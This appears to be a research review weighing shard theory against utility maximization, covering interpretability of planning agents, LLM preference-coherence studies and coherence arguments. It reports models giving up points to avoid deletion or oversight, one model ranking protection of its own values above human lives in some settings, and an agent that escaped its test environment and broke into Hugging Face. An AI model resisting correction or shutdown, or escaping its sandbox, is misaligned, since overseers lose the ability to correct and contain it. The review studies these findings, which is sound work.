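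To check that the plans affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the activations to erase the short route from the plan and insert the first step of the long one. When the route was for the agent itself, it took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When the route was for a box, the edit worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random edits of the same size worked much less often. They also found evidence of planning in an agent with a ResNet, a convolutional network without the recurrence. Search may be awkward for such networks, but they can evidently learn something like it when the task requires it. The cheese task didn't, since heading for the top right and then looking around was good enough in training.

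*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the algorithm in the weights of a similar agent. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will go that way. Other weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Competing paths from the same square suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Wiping the stored activations of the 59 channels that hold the paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels.

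Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that training produces. On this view, the path activations work as a value function, because they determine which moves are worth making. But this value function differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so a path of 8 steps should be worth 0.2 less than a path of 6, yet the activations contain no such penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target sooner, and the agent tends to take the first path that connects. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

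This example separates the three meanings of "it has a utility function". The goal "get the boxes onto the targets and waste no steps" predicts the agent's behavior very well on ordinary levels. As a claim about mechanism, it is roughly right about the boxes but wrong about the wasted steps, and someone who relied on it would mispredict the agent on levels where the longer path connects first.

The agent behaves as if it has one fixed objective, but every level rewarded the same thing, so training never gave it a reason to have two. An agent with a single objective would look exactly like an agent with a box-pushing shard that is active in every level. The competition between paths resembles the bidding that Pope and Turner describe, except that all the bids are for ways of doing the same task.

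A more recent result, from *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is purely mathematical. The paper considers an agent that starts at the root of a tree and moves from node to node, backing up at dead ends, until it finds the goal. It proves that training can produce a search circuit in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) even if the only reward comes at the goal. Training on trees one and two levels deep is enough for the agent to succeed on deeper ones. However, each node is labeled as the goal or not, and the circuit searches for whichever node has the goal label. The proof therefore covers how an agent learns to search, but not how it acquires a goal. Such a circuit could serve a shard as easily as a utility function.

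### A chess network that overrules itself

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. It normally combines a network with a separate search program, but the network plays very well on its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead internally. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, move 1 is the player's move, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's next move.

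The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on the square where move 3 ends reduced the log odds of the correct move 1 by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most important of the 61 unrelated squares was only 0.55. A simple probe could predict move 3 from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

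They didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In positions with two about equally good first moves, interfering with the later moves of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Some parts of the network mattered mainly when checkmate was near, and others mainly when it wasn't. This is context dependence in how the network looks for a good move, not in what counts as one. Cruz couldn't rule out that all of this is sophisticated pattern matching.

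Chess is also an easy place to find look-ahead. The network learned by imitating moves chosen by a search program, which an earlier network guided, rather than by collecting rewards itself. Looking ahead would have made it better at this imitation.

The most relevant result for shards comes from the puzzles the network gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out, after each layer, the move the network would make if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output didn't. The look-ahead was still working in these positions, and future moves still affected the output. But the right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move that neither captured anything nor gave check.

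Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. They tested this by changing activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 it had solved before, so caution helps in some positions.

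This is the clearest case so far of two influences competing inside one trained network, and one of them involves look-ahead. It also makes the network's utility function hard to identify. The obvious candidate is the network's second output, which estimates its chances of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, that output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chooses. The training doesn't explain the choice either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training targets, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average.

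The network's caution seems to be a rule of thumb for winning that misfires in unusual positions, rather than a rival goal. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard covers both rules of thumb and rival goals. But if we describe the network as trying to win and making random mistakes, we miss that its mistakes tend to favor safety, and we wouldn't know how to correct them. The complete engine is closer to a single-minded player. Given enough time, its search program finds the forgotten moves, although it needs more time than it would if it took its suggestions from the network's second-to-last layer.

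## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Larger language models come close to choosing as if they had one utility function when every question has the same form and setting. Their answers are harder to fit with a single utility function when researchers vary the stakes or the task around the question. The utilities that do fit may have little influence on what the models do elsewhere.

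### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

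A model may pick the parrot in only 17 of the 20 tries, so the utilities have to allow for some randomness. Instead of one number, each outcome gets a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is the chance that a draw from x's curve beats a draw from y's:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are ½, the model should pick x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If a third outcome z has a mean of −1 and the same variance, the model should pick x over z 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the procedure needs answers for only about 9,000 of them. The researchers test the utilities' predictions on pairs they held back.

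For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.0% of held-out pairs. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues give a baseline of 50.3%, from a simulated model that answers at random. The utilities fit more capable models better, and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

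Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The utility of "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" was closer to the average of the two outcomes' utilities. Even when the prompt gave no probabilities, the utility of an uncertain outcome, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

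Mazeika and colleagues then asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance with a whole museum to choose from. But these questions still ask about preferences, so the result mainly shows that the models' preferences stay consistent when the question is asked in a different way. It is weaker evidence that the utilities guide what a model does when nobody asks what it prefers.

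The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates. For N units of some good, such as lives saved in one country, a curve of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

often fits very well, and one can then calculate how many units of one good are worth one unit of another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly.

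Another of their results complicates the picture of a single, stable utility function. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides each payment by 1 plus the delay in months. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, because the $1,500 is then worth only $750 to it. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. If it applies the same curve again a year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Surveying the agent on a single day wouldn't reveal this, because each day's choices fit a utility function.

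The same goes for context. A single utility function fits the two-shard agent perfectly as long as the agent stays in the kitchen. The forced-choice prompt also keeps the context nearly constant, since its wording hardly varies from one question to the next, so both accounts would predict a good fit there.

### Raising the stakes

A harder test varies how much is at stake. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximize their points, but added that choosing 3 would bring a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each used a different penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each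 model answered 50 times at every level.

Severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category, but Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five as coherent trade-offs. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the three points more and more often as the restrictions on its capabilities grew. The other four had a sharp threshold, and three of those concerned deletion. Another 17 combinations showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

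The models may be more coherent than the figure of five in 48 suggests. An agent whose one utility function includes points but not computing power would choose 3 at every level, which would count as no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved this way for most penalties but gave up the points as soon as there was any risk of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk until it reached 50%. If we read the levels as probabilities, Sonnet's choice fits a utility function in which deletion is as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. At a 40% risk, choosing 3 is then worth at least 3 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, as much as safely choosing 2. At a 50% risk, it is worth at most 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. We should expect sharp thresholds like these from a utility maximizer that makes no mistakes.

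The unstable patterns in 22 of the 48 combinations are harder to reconcile with a single utility function. They often arose because a model avoided a penalty at one level but accepted it more often at a higher one. Some of this could be chance. With 50 answers per level, a true rate of 50% will typically be measured as about 7 percentage points too high or too low, which is enough to make a smooth curve look uneven.

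Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid deletion only because a deleted model can't earn points in later rounds. They told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed that reason. The results didn't fit a pure strategy of maximizing points over time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied how desirable the outcomes were. An agent that prefers three juices to an hour with a friend should also prefer four juices to that hour. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose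 each version at least as often as the less desirable one below it.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these seven-step curves never went down. When the models compared two steps directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they didn't misunderstand the ladders. The table shows the percentage of curves that never went down for models tested both with and without time to reason before answering.

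| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less so. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest, which counts against a simple rule that coherence grows with scale. However, smaller models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

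This test is strict, because a curve fails if it has even one small dip. A smooth rising curve still fitted the data well on average, and a statement's place on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of the ladders. The test is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it also had unusually flat curves. A model that never chooses a statement about pets over one about saving lives, however high the pet statement is on its ladder, passes without showing much about how it values pets.

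The failure rate varied by category. Without reasoning, 68% of the curves about life and species had no dip, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would affect every category equally, and suspect that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But noise could also affect categories unevenly, because it reverses choices most often when two options are close in value, and some categories may contain more close calls. Still, the models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, even when that choice conflicted with their choice one step up, which supports Ajayi and colleagues' reading.

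### Reddit posts and school essays

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held under changes such as translation, rephrasing and unrelated text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task the model was doing when it faced the question. A model had to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before it answered. Five models compared every pair of 50 outcomes in each of the five settings.

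The overall rankings hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whether it was writing an essay or a Reddit post. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to the AI's own values or design above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings.

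Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across the five settings. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting, calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, and compared each pair's largest rate with its smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. The median ratio was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of this spread would appear even if the setting made no difference, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest.

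A second experiment gives a better idea of how much of the variation is noise. The models compared 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy or "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons between settings. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, did so in 5%. All five models also shifted toward countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and toward the Global North when they had no task.

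A context-indexed utility function describes this behavior well. The two-shard agent also trades juice against company at different rates in different rooms, though it prefers more of both everywhere. But Trhlik and colleagues don't separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user wants. A ghostwriter with stable values would also give different answers for a school essay and a Reddit post.

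### Working for what they prefer

A utility function that predicts answers to questions may not predict other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the text won a competition. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

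If the outcomes a model ranks highly motivate it, it should write better when one of them is offered as a prize. Judges who didn't know about the prizes preferred the text written for the higher-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models had room to improve. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped too. The models also took account of what the sponsor would pay for, because their texts got worse when the money would go to something plainly harmful. Perhaps they didn't believe the prizes were real, or the difference between two good causes was too small to matter. On the simplest reading, though, the fitted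 utilities describe how these models answer questions about outcomes but are little guide to how hard they work for those outcomes.

A shard that is active in the survey could be inactive while the model writes, or the model could have no lasting preference about the outcomes at all. The result fits both explanations equally well, and the shard explanation is too easy to give after the fact.

Preferences about tasks look more robust. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models chose between short and long versions of the same exercise, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. They were more inclined to pick the short version when the exercise was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest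 answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, and would choose an otherwise similar question without this problem about 86% of the time.

When choosing between questions, models with greater general ability tended to have fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). This replicates Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with ability, this time with choices that commit the model to doing something. However, some models strongly favored either the first or the second option listed, which produces cycles when the order is random. Without the six worst cases, the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the same correction left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

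In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models how likely various medical diagnoses were and what they would decide, then worked out how much weight on each kind of mistake would best explain the decisions. Many models were fairly consistent, but they were often poor at describing the weights implied by their own decisions, or at adopting weights that a user specified. We might expect an agent with an explicit utility function to describe its own weights better, though people often can't state their trade-offs accurately either.

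### Noise or context?

Inconsistent choices can be random or systematic, and only systematic dependence on context is what shard theory predicts. Suppose three agents spend half their time in the kitchen and half in the park, and each chooses X over Y half the time overall. One flips a coin. Another is the two-shard agent, which always takes X in the kitchen and Y in the park. The last takes X 80% of the time in the kitchen and 20% of the time in the park. If we record X as 1 and Y as 0, the variance of each agent's choices splits into two parts:

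total variance = average variance within a room + variance between the rooms' averages

| Agent | Within a room | Between rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flipper | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two-shard agent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Someone who doesn't record the room can't tell these agents apart. Mazeika and colleagues' method would give X and Y the same average utility for all three and treat their choices as noise. To separate randomness from the effect of the room, we have to repeat the same choice in one room and then compare rooms. Similarly, the models that favor the first option look erratic when the order is random, but anyone who knows the order can predict their choices.

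Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to the variance within a room. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

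For example, suppose a coding agent's program passes a test in 8 of 10 attempts. Its average result is 0.8 and the target is 1, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.2, so variance accounts for 80% of it. An agent that passes in only 2 of 10 attempts has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.64, so the share is 20%. If it never passes, the share is 0%. A high share therefore doesn't mean a model is unreliable overall. An agent that improves from 2 passes to 8 becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, because its squared bias falls while its variance stays the same.

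The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. All of these models have newer successors. The clearest result was that variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance's share was clearly larger in the long attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate.

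On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions their bias fell faster. The researchers found the same pattern in small transformers trained to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these transformers got larger, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

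Letting models reason for longer by raising their official budget slightly reduced the share of variance for every model but Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. (The paper also includes a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein on whether people see more intelligent beings as less coherent.)

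Hägele and colleagues take their results to suggest that advanced AI will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be right about tasks with a known correct answer, but their measure doesn't show whether a model has one utility function. The two-shard agent has no variance in either room, and averaging ten of its answers in the park would still give Y. And a noisy agent could still have a single goal that it pursues badly.

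These experiments don't always separate noise from the effects of context. For the science and general knowledge questions, each attempt came with a different random set of worked examples, so a systematic reaction to those examples would count as variance. Something similar could happen during long reasoning, because a shard's context includes the agent's current thoughts, and a language model's earlier words affect its later ones. If a random early word choice activates one influence instead of another, the rest of the attempt may follow quite predictably. This would make variance grow with length, but so would accumulating mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the growth.

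### From choices to mechanisms

None of the fits described so far requires a utility function inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues looked for one by training linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations. On a small Llama model, the probes predicted choices little better than chance, but on the 70-billion-parameter version they did so almost as accurately as the fitted utilities. The larger model's activations therefore contain information about how it will rank outcomes, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information to choose.

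In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that tracks which of two tasks the model will choose. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the choice. The direction also worked for other characters the model was told to play. A probe trained on the usual helpful assistant could predict and steer the choices of an evil character whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's.

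A shared direction is compatible with preferences that change completely, so it may not be the utility function that the surveys were missing. The two-shard agent computes a total score for each plan in both the kitchen and the park. A probe for that score would work in both places, and raising the score of Y would make the agent more likely to choose Y in either, even though the weights that produce the score differ between them. Gilg and colleagues may have found a common place where the model represents how much it favors an option, whatever makes it favor that option at the moment.

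The evil character is also a reason not to treat every effect of context as a shard. A few lines of instructions can reverse a model's preferences without any new reward. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people can presumably reverse its preferences when the prompt only hints at a character, as a Reddit post might. Beliefs can have a similar effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in games with a partner, an agent with the same preferences can value an action differently if it plans differently or expects the partner to respond differently.

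Determining whether shards explain the shift between essays and Reddit posts would require knowing what the models were rewarded for in each kind of writing. The surveys compare the models' choices across settings, but they don't vary the models' earlier rewards.

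## Would training or reflection turn shards into a utility maximizer?

Training and reflection would probably make an agent's trade-offs more consistent, but neither has to produce one fixed utility function. Training removes the inconsistencies that reduce reward during training, and reflection removes those that the agent notices and dislikes. An agent can go through both and still weigh the same things differently in different situations.

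### Selling an hour and buying it back

The two-shard agent values an hour with its friend at half a juice in the kitchen and at three juices in the park. Suppose a trader meets it in the kitchen and offers 1 juice for 1 hour. The agent gains 2 points of juice and loses 1 point of company by its kitchen weights, so it accepts. Later, in the park, the trader offers to sell the hour back for 2 juices. The agent now gains 3 points of company and loses 2 points of juice, so it accepts. It ends up with the same number of hours and 1 fewer juice. This is a money pump, and the trader can repeat it every day. The trader could make almost 2.5 juices a round by giving barely more than half a juice in the kitchen and asking for just under three in the park.

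An agent with fixed weights can't lose juice this way. If it values an hour at 1.5 juices everywhere, it turns down both offers. At any fixed rate, a trade it accepts never lowers the total value of its hours and juices, so no series of trades can leave it with the same hours and fewer juices.

Foresight helps too. If an agent knows in the kitchen what will happen in the park, it can see that the first trade leads to a loss and decline it. But foresight doesn't prevent every loss. Because the agent would choose Y over X in the park, it will give up 1 juice in the kitchen to commit itself to X. It ends up with 2 juices and 1 hour, although it could have had 3 juices and 1 hour by choosing X in the park. An agent with fixed weights has no reason to give up juice for this commitment.

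Whether the agent has lost anything depends on what it cares about. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger, who paid to fly to Paris and then paid again to fly home. The passenger wanted a few days in Paris and got them. If the two-shard agent cared where it gained and lost its juice and hours, the trades might likewise have benefited it, since each one earned it a point in the room where it was made.

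But we defined the agent as caring only about how much juice and company it gets. The two trades together leave it 2 points worse off by its kitchen weights and 1 point worse off by its park weights. So whether it looks back on the day from the kitchen or the park, it would rather have refused both trades.

### What training removes

In a 2026 comment on Shah's post about coherence arguments, Yudkowsky argued that training pushes AI systems toward coherent preferences. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. This behavior always maximizes some utility function over histories, but Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning would remove such preferences, because strategies that run in circles score badly when trainers grade later outcomes.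 He thinks this is also why animals mostly behave as if they rank the things they want.

Yudkowsky gives a real example from July 2026, which *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes. An agent running on OpenAI models was so intent on a cybersecurity benchmark that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An agent with arbitrary circular preferences would presumably have been too disorganized to do this. The incident is good evidence that training can make an agent persistently pursue an outcome within one task, but weaker evidence about whether the same agent would make the same trade-offs in a different task.

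One commenter replied that this argument assumes an agent that cares mainly about outcomes. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a good reason to expect such agents, but said Shah's point was only that the case for dangerous AI needs a reason of this kind.

The commenter described a play stock market in a classroom where the students don't care about the fake money, only about making the prices show funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone else answered that these students would soon go broke, and consistent traders would then dominate the market. That seems right about the market, but the broke students would still want what they wanted before, so competition can change which agents have influence without changing what any of them prefers.

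Training does change the agent itself, and we can work out how much it would change the two-shard agent. Suppose every training episode takes the agent through both rooms. In the kitchen, it is offered 1 juice for an hour, and in the park, an hour for 2 juices. At the end of the episode, it gets a reward of 1 per juice and 1.5 per hour.

| Trades the agent accepts | Change in juices | Change in hours | Change in reward |
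|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells in the kitchen | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Buys in the park | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Both | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Refusing both trades earns the most, so training will tend to make both rarer. But to refuse these offers, the agent only has to value an hour at more than 1 juice in the kitchen and less than 2 in the park. It could settle on 1.1 in the kitchen and 1.9 in the park and get full reward. A new trader who pays 1.2 juices for an hour in the kitchen and charges 1.8 in the park would still make 0.6 juices a round. Training with many different prices would narrow the gap between the agent's valuations in the two rooms.

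Training could also create the gap. Suppose each episode takes place in one room, and the reward in the kitchen is 2 × juices + hours, while the reward in the park is juices + 3 × hours. The two-shard agent then earns as much as any agent can, and an agent with one exchange rate for both rooms would do worse if the offers were varied enough. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works best when a single later grade covers everything the agent did, and less well when a model learns many separate tasks from separate graders. The maze-solving network's tendency to go to the top-right corner also survived training, where it barely reduced the reward because the cheese was always near that corner.

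### Do capable agents have to care about outcomes?

In a 2026 essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a more general argument for expecting AI to be outcome-focused. An AI system that can run a company for years or found a new science must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. Byrnes sees only two practical ways. The system may search for actions that achieve its goals, as planning and reinforcement learning algorithms do, or it may imitate people who already know what to do. A system that imitates people also picks up some of their scruples. Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their abilities from imitation and are less worrying as a result.

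However, AI systems can't learn by imitation when there is nobody to imitate. Byrnes imagines sealing them in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find that they have invented whole new fields. With no human text on those fields, they would have had to decide for themselves which of their ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they could judge those ideas only by their results, and that what they had learned from people would make up less and less of what guided them.

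A commenter objected that humans invented science without becoming ruthless. Byrnes agreed, but credited our evolved social instincts and said nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into AI. Another commenter thought it more likely than not that a good character trained into a language model could survive if developers kept reinforcing it. Byrnes replied that this kind of training relies on patterns in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. The further a model moves from that writing, the less reason we have to expect the training to work.

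Even if Byrnes is right, an agent that cares only about outcomes need not have fixed weights. The two-shard agent cares only about juice and company, and it still changes its exchange rate from room to room. Nor does a fixed utility function require a single desire. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that maximizes

U = log(log(staples)) + log(log(paperclips))

which would go on making both forever, because each additional staple or paperclip is worth less than the one before. Arguments that AI will be ruthless and arguments that its trade-offs will be consistent can therefore succeed or fail separately.

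### A force toward coherence

Grace argues that incoherence creates incentives to remove it, a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. An incoherent agent may want to change its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete it. AI Impacts similarly concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure toward coherence if it starts out at least slightly goal-directed.

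Grace's example is an assistant that can buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant has a reason to change if it is driven by a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, with strengths that vary from one comparison to the next. We could always say instead that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

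Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the arguing couple to resolve the dispute and drive off. The pressure toward coherence therefore depends on the agent's internal conflicts, which can remain even when a utility function fits its behavior.

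Grace also guesses how an agent's preferences would change as it became more coherent. If the agent started out indifferent between a red ball and anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it would be more likely to settle on a rate of 12 blue balls per red ball than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It would want roughly what it wanted before but waste less effort working against itself. Grace therefore thinks that coherence usually leads to more goal-directed behavior, and hence to at least slightly more risk.

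Grace points out that an agent that simply values red balls more on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. Its owner may still want to change it. If you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money. The same could happen to an agent that really does value juice more in kitchens.

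Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. People still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, which suggests the pressure on humans has been weak. But computers have done in decades some things that took evolution far longer, and an AI system may be able to edit itself much more easily than a human can.

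### Would the agent choose a utility function?

Turner accepts that many kinds of shard agents would eventually come close to maximizing expected utility, but he considers this a fairly mild claim. His example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does its job badly and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Both shards would favor a way of making decisions that avoids this. Turner thinks the agent would adopt a utility function to help it make better decisions, and would judge any proposed function by the values it already has.

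A shard-based agent choosing a utility function for itself would reject one whose maximum was a universe half full of tiny dog-like objects and half full of tiny diamond-like ones, if it could foresee this result. It also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in bizarre situations it never expects to face. Turner therefore expects the chosen function to recommend mostly normal behavior.

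We can treat adopting a yardstick as another plan that shards bid for. Suppose the two-shard agent is about to receive the trader's original offers: in the kitchen, 1 juice in exchange for an hour, and in the park, an hour in exchange for 2 juices. It considers four rules for the day.

| Rule | Change in juices | Change in hours | Value by kitchen weights | Value by park weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
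| Use each room's weights in that room | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Use kitchen weights everywhere | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Use park weights everywhere | −2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Count an hour as 1.5 juices everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule beats the agent's current behavior under both sets of weights, as Turner's argument suggests. But an agent that reflects in the kitchen would prefer to use its kitchen weights everywhere, and one that reflects in the park would prefer to use its park weights. Either choice is worse than keeping the current behavior when judged by the other location's weights. Reflection favors some fixed rate in this example, but which one depends on where the agent reflects.

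Whether the agent would want to change also depends on how often the trader turns up. Suppose that on nine days out of ten, the agent gets the kitchen offer but no offer in the park. By its kitchen weights, its current behavior earns 9 × 1 − 2 = 7 points over the ten days, while the 1.5 rule earns nothing. In the kitchen, it would then prefer to stay as it is and accept an occasional loss.

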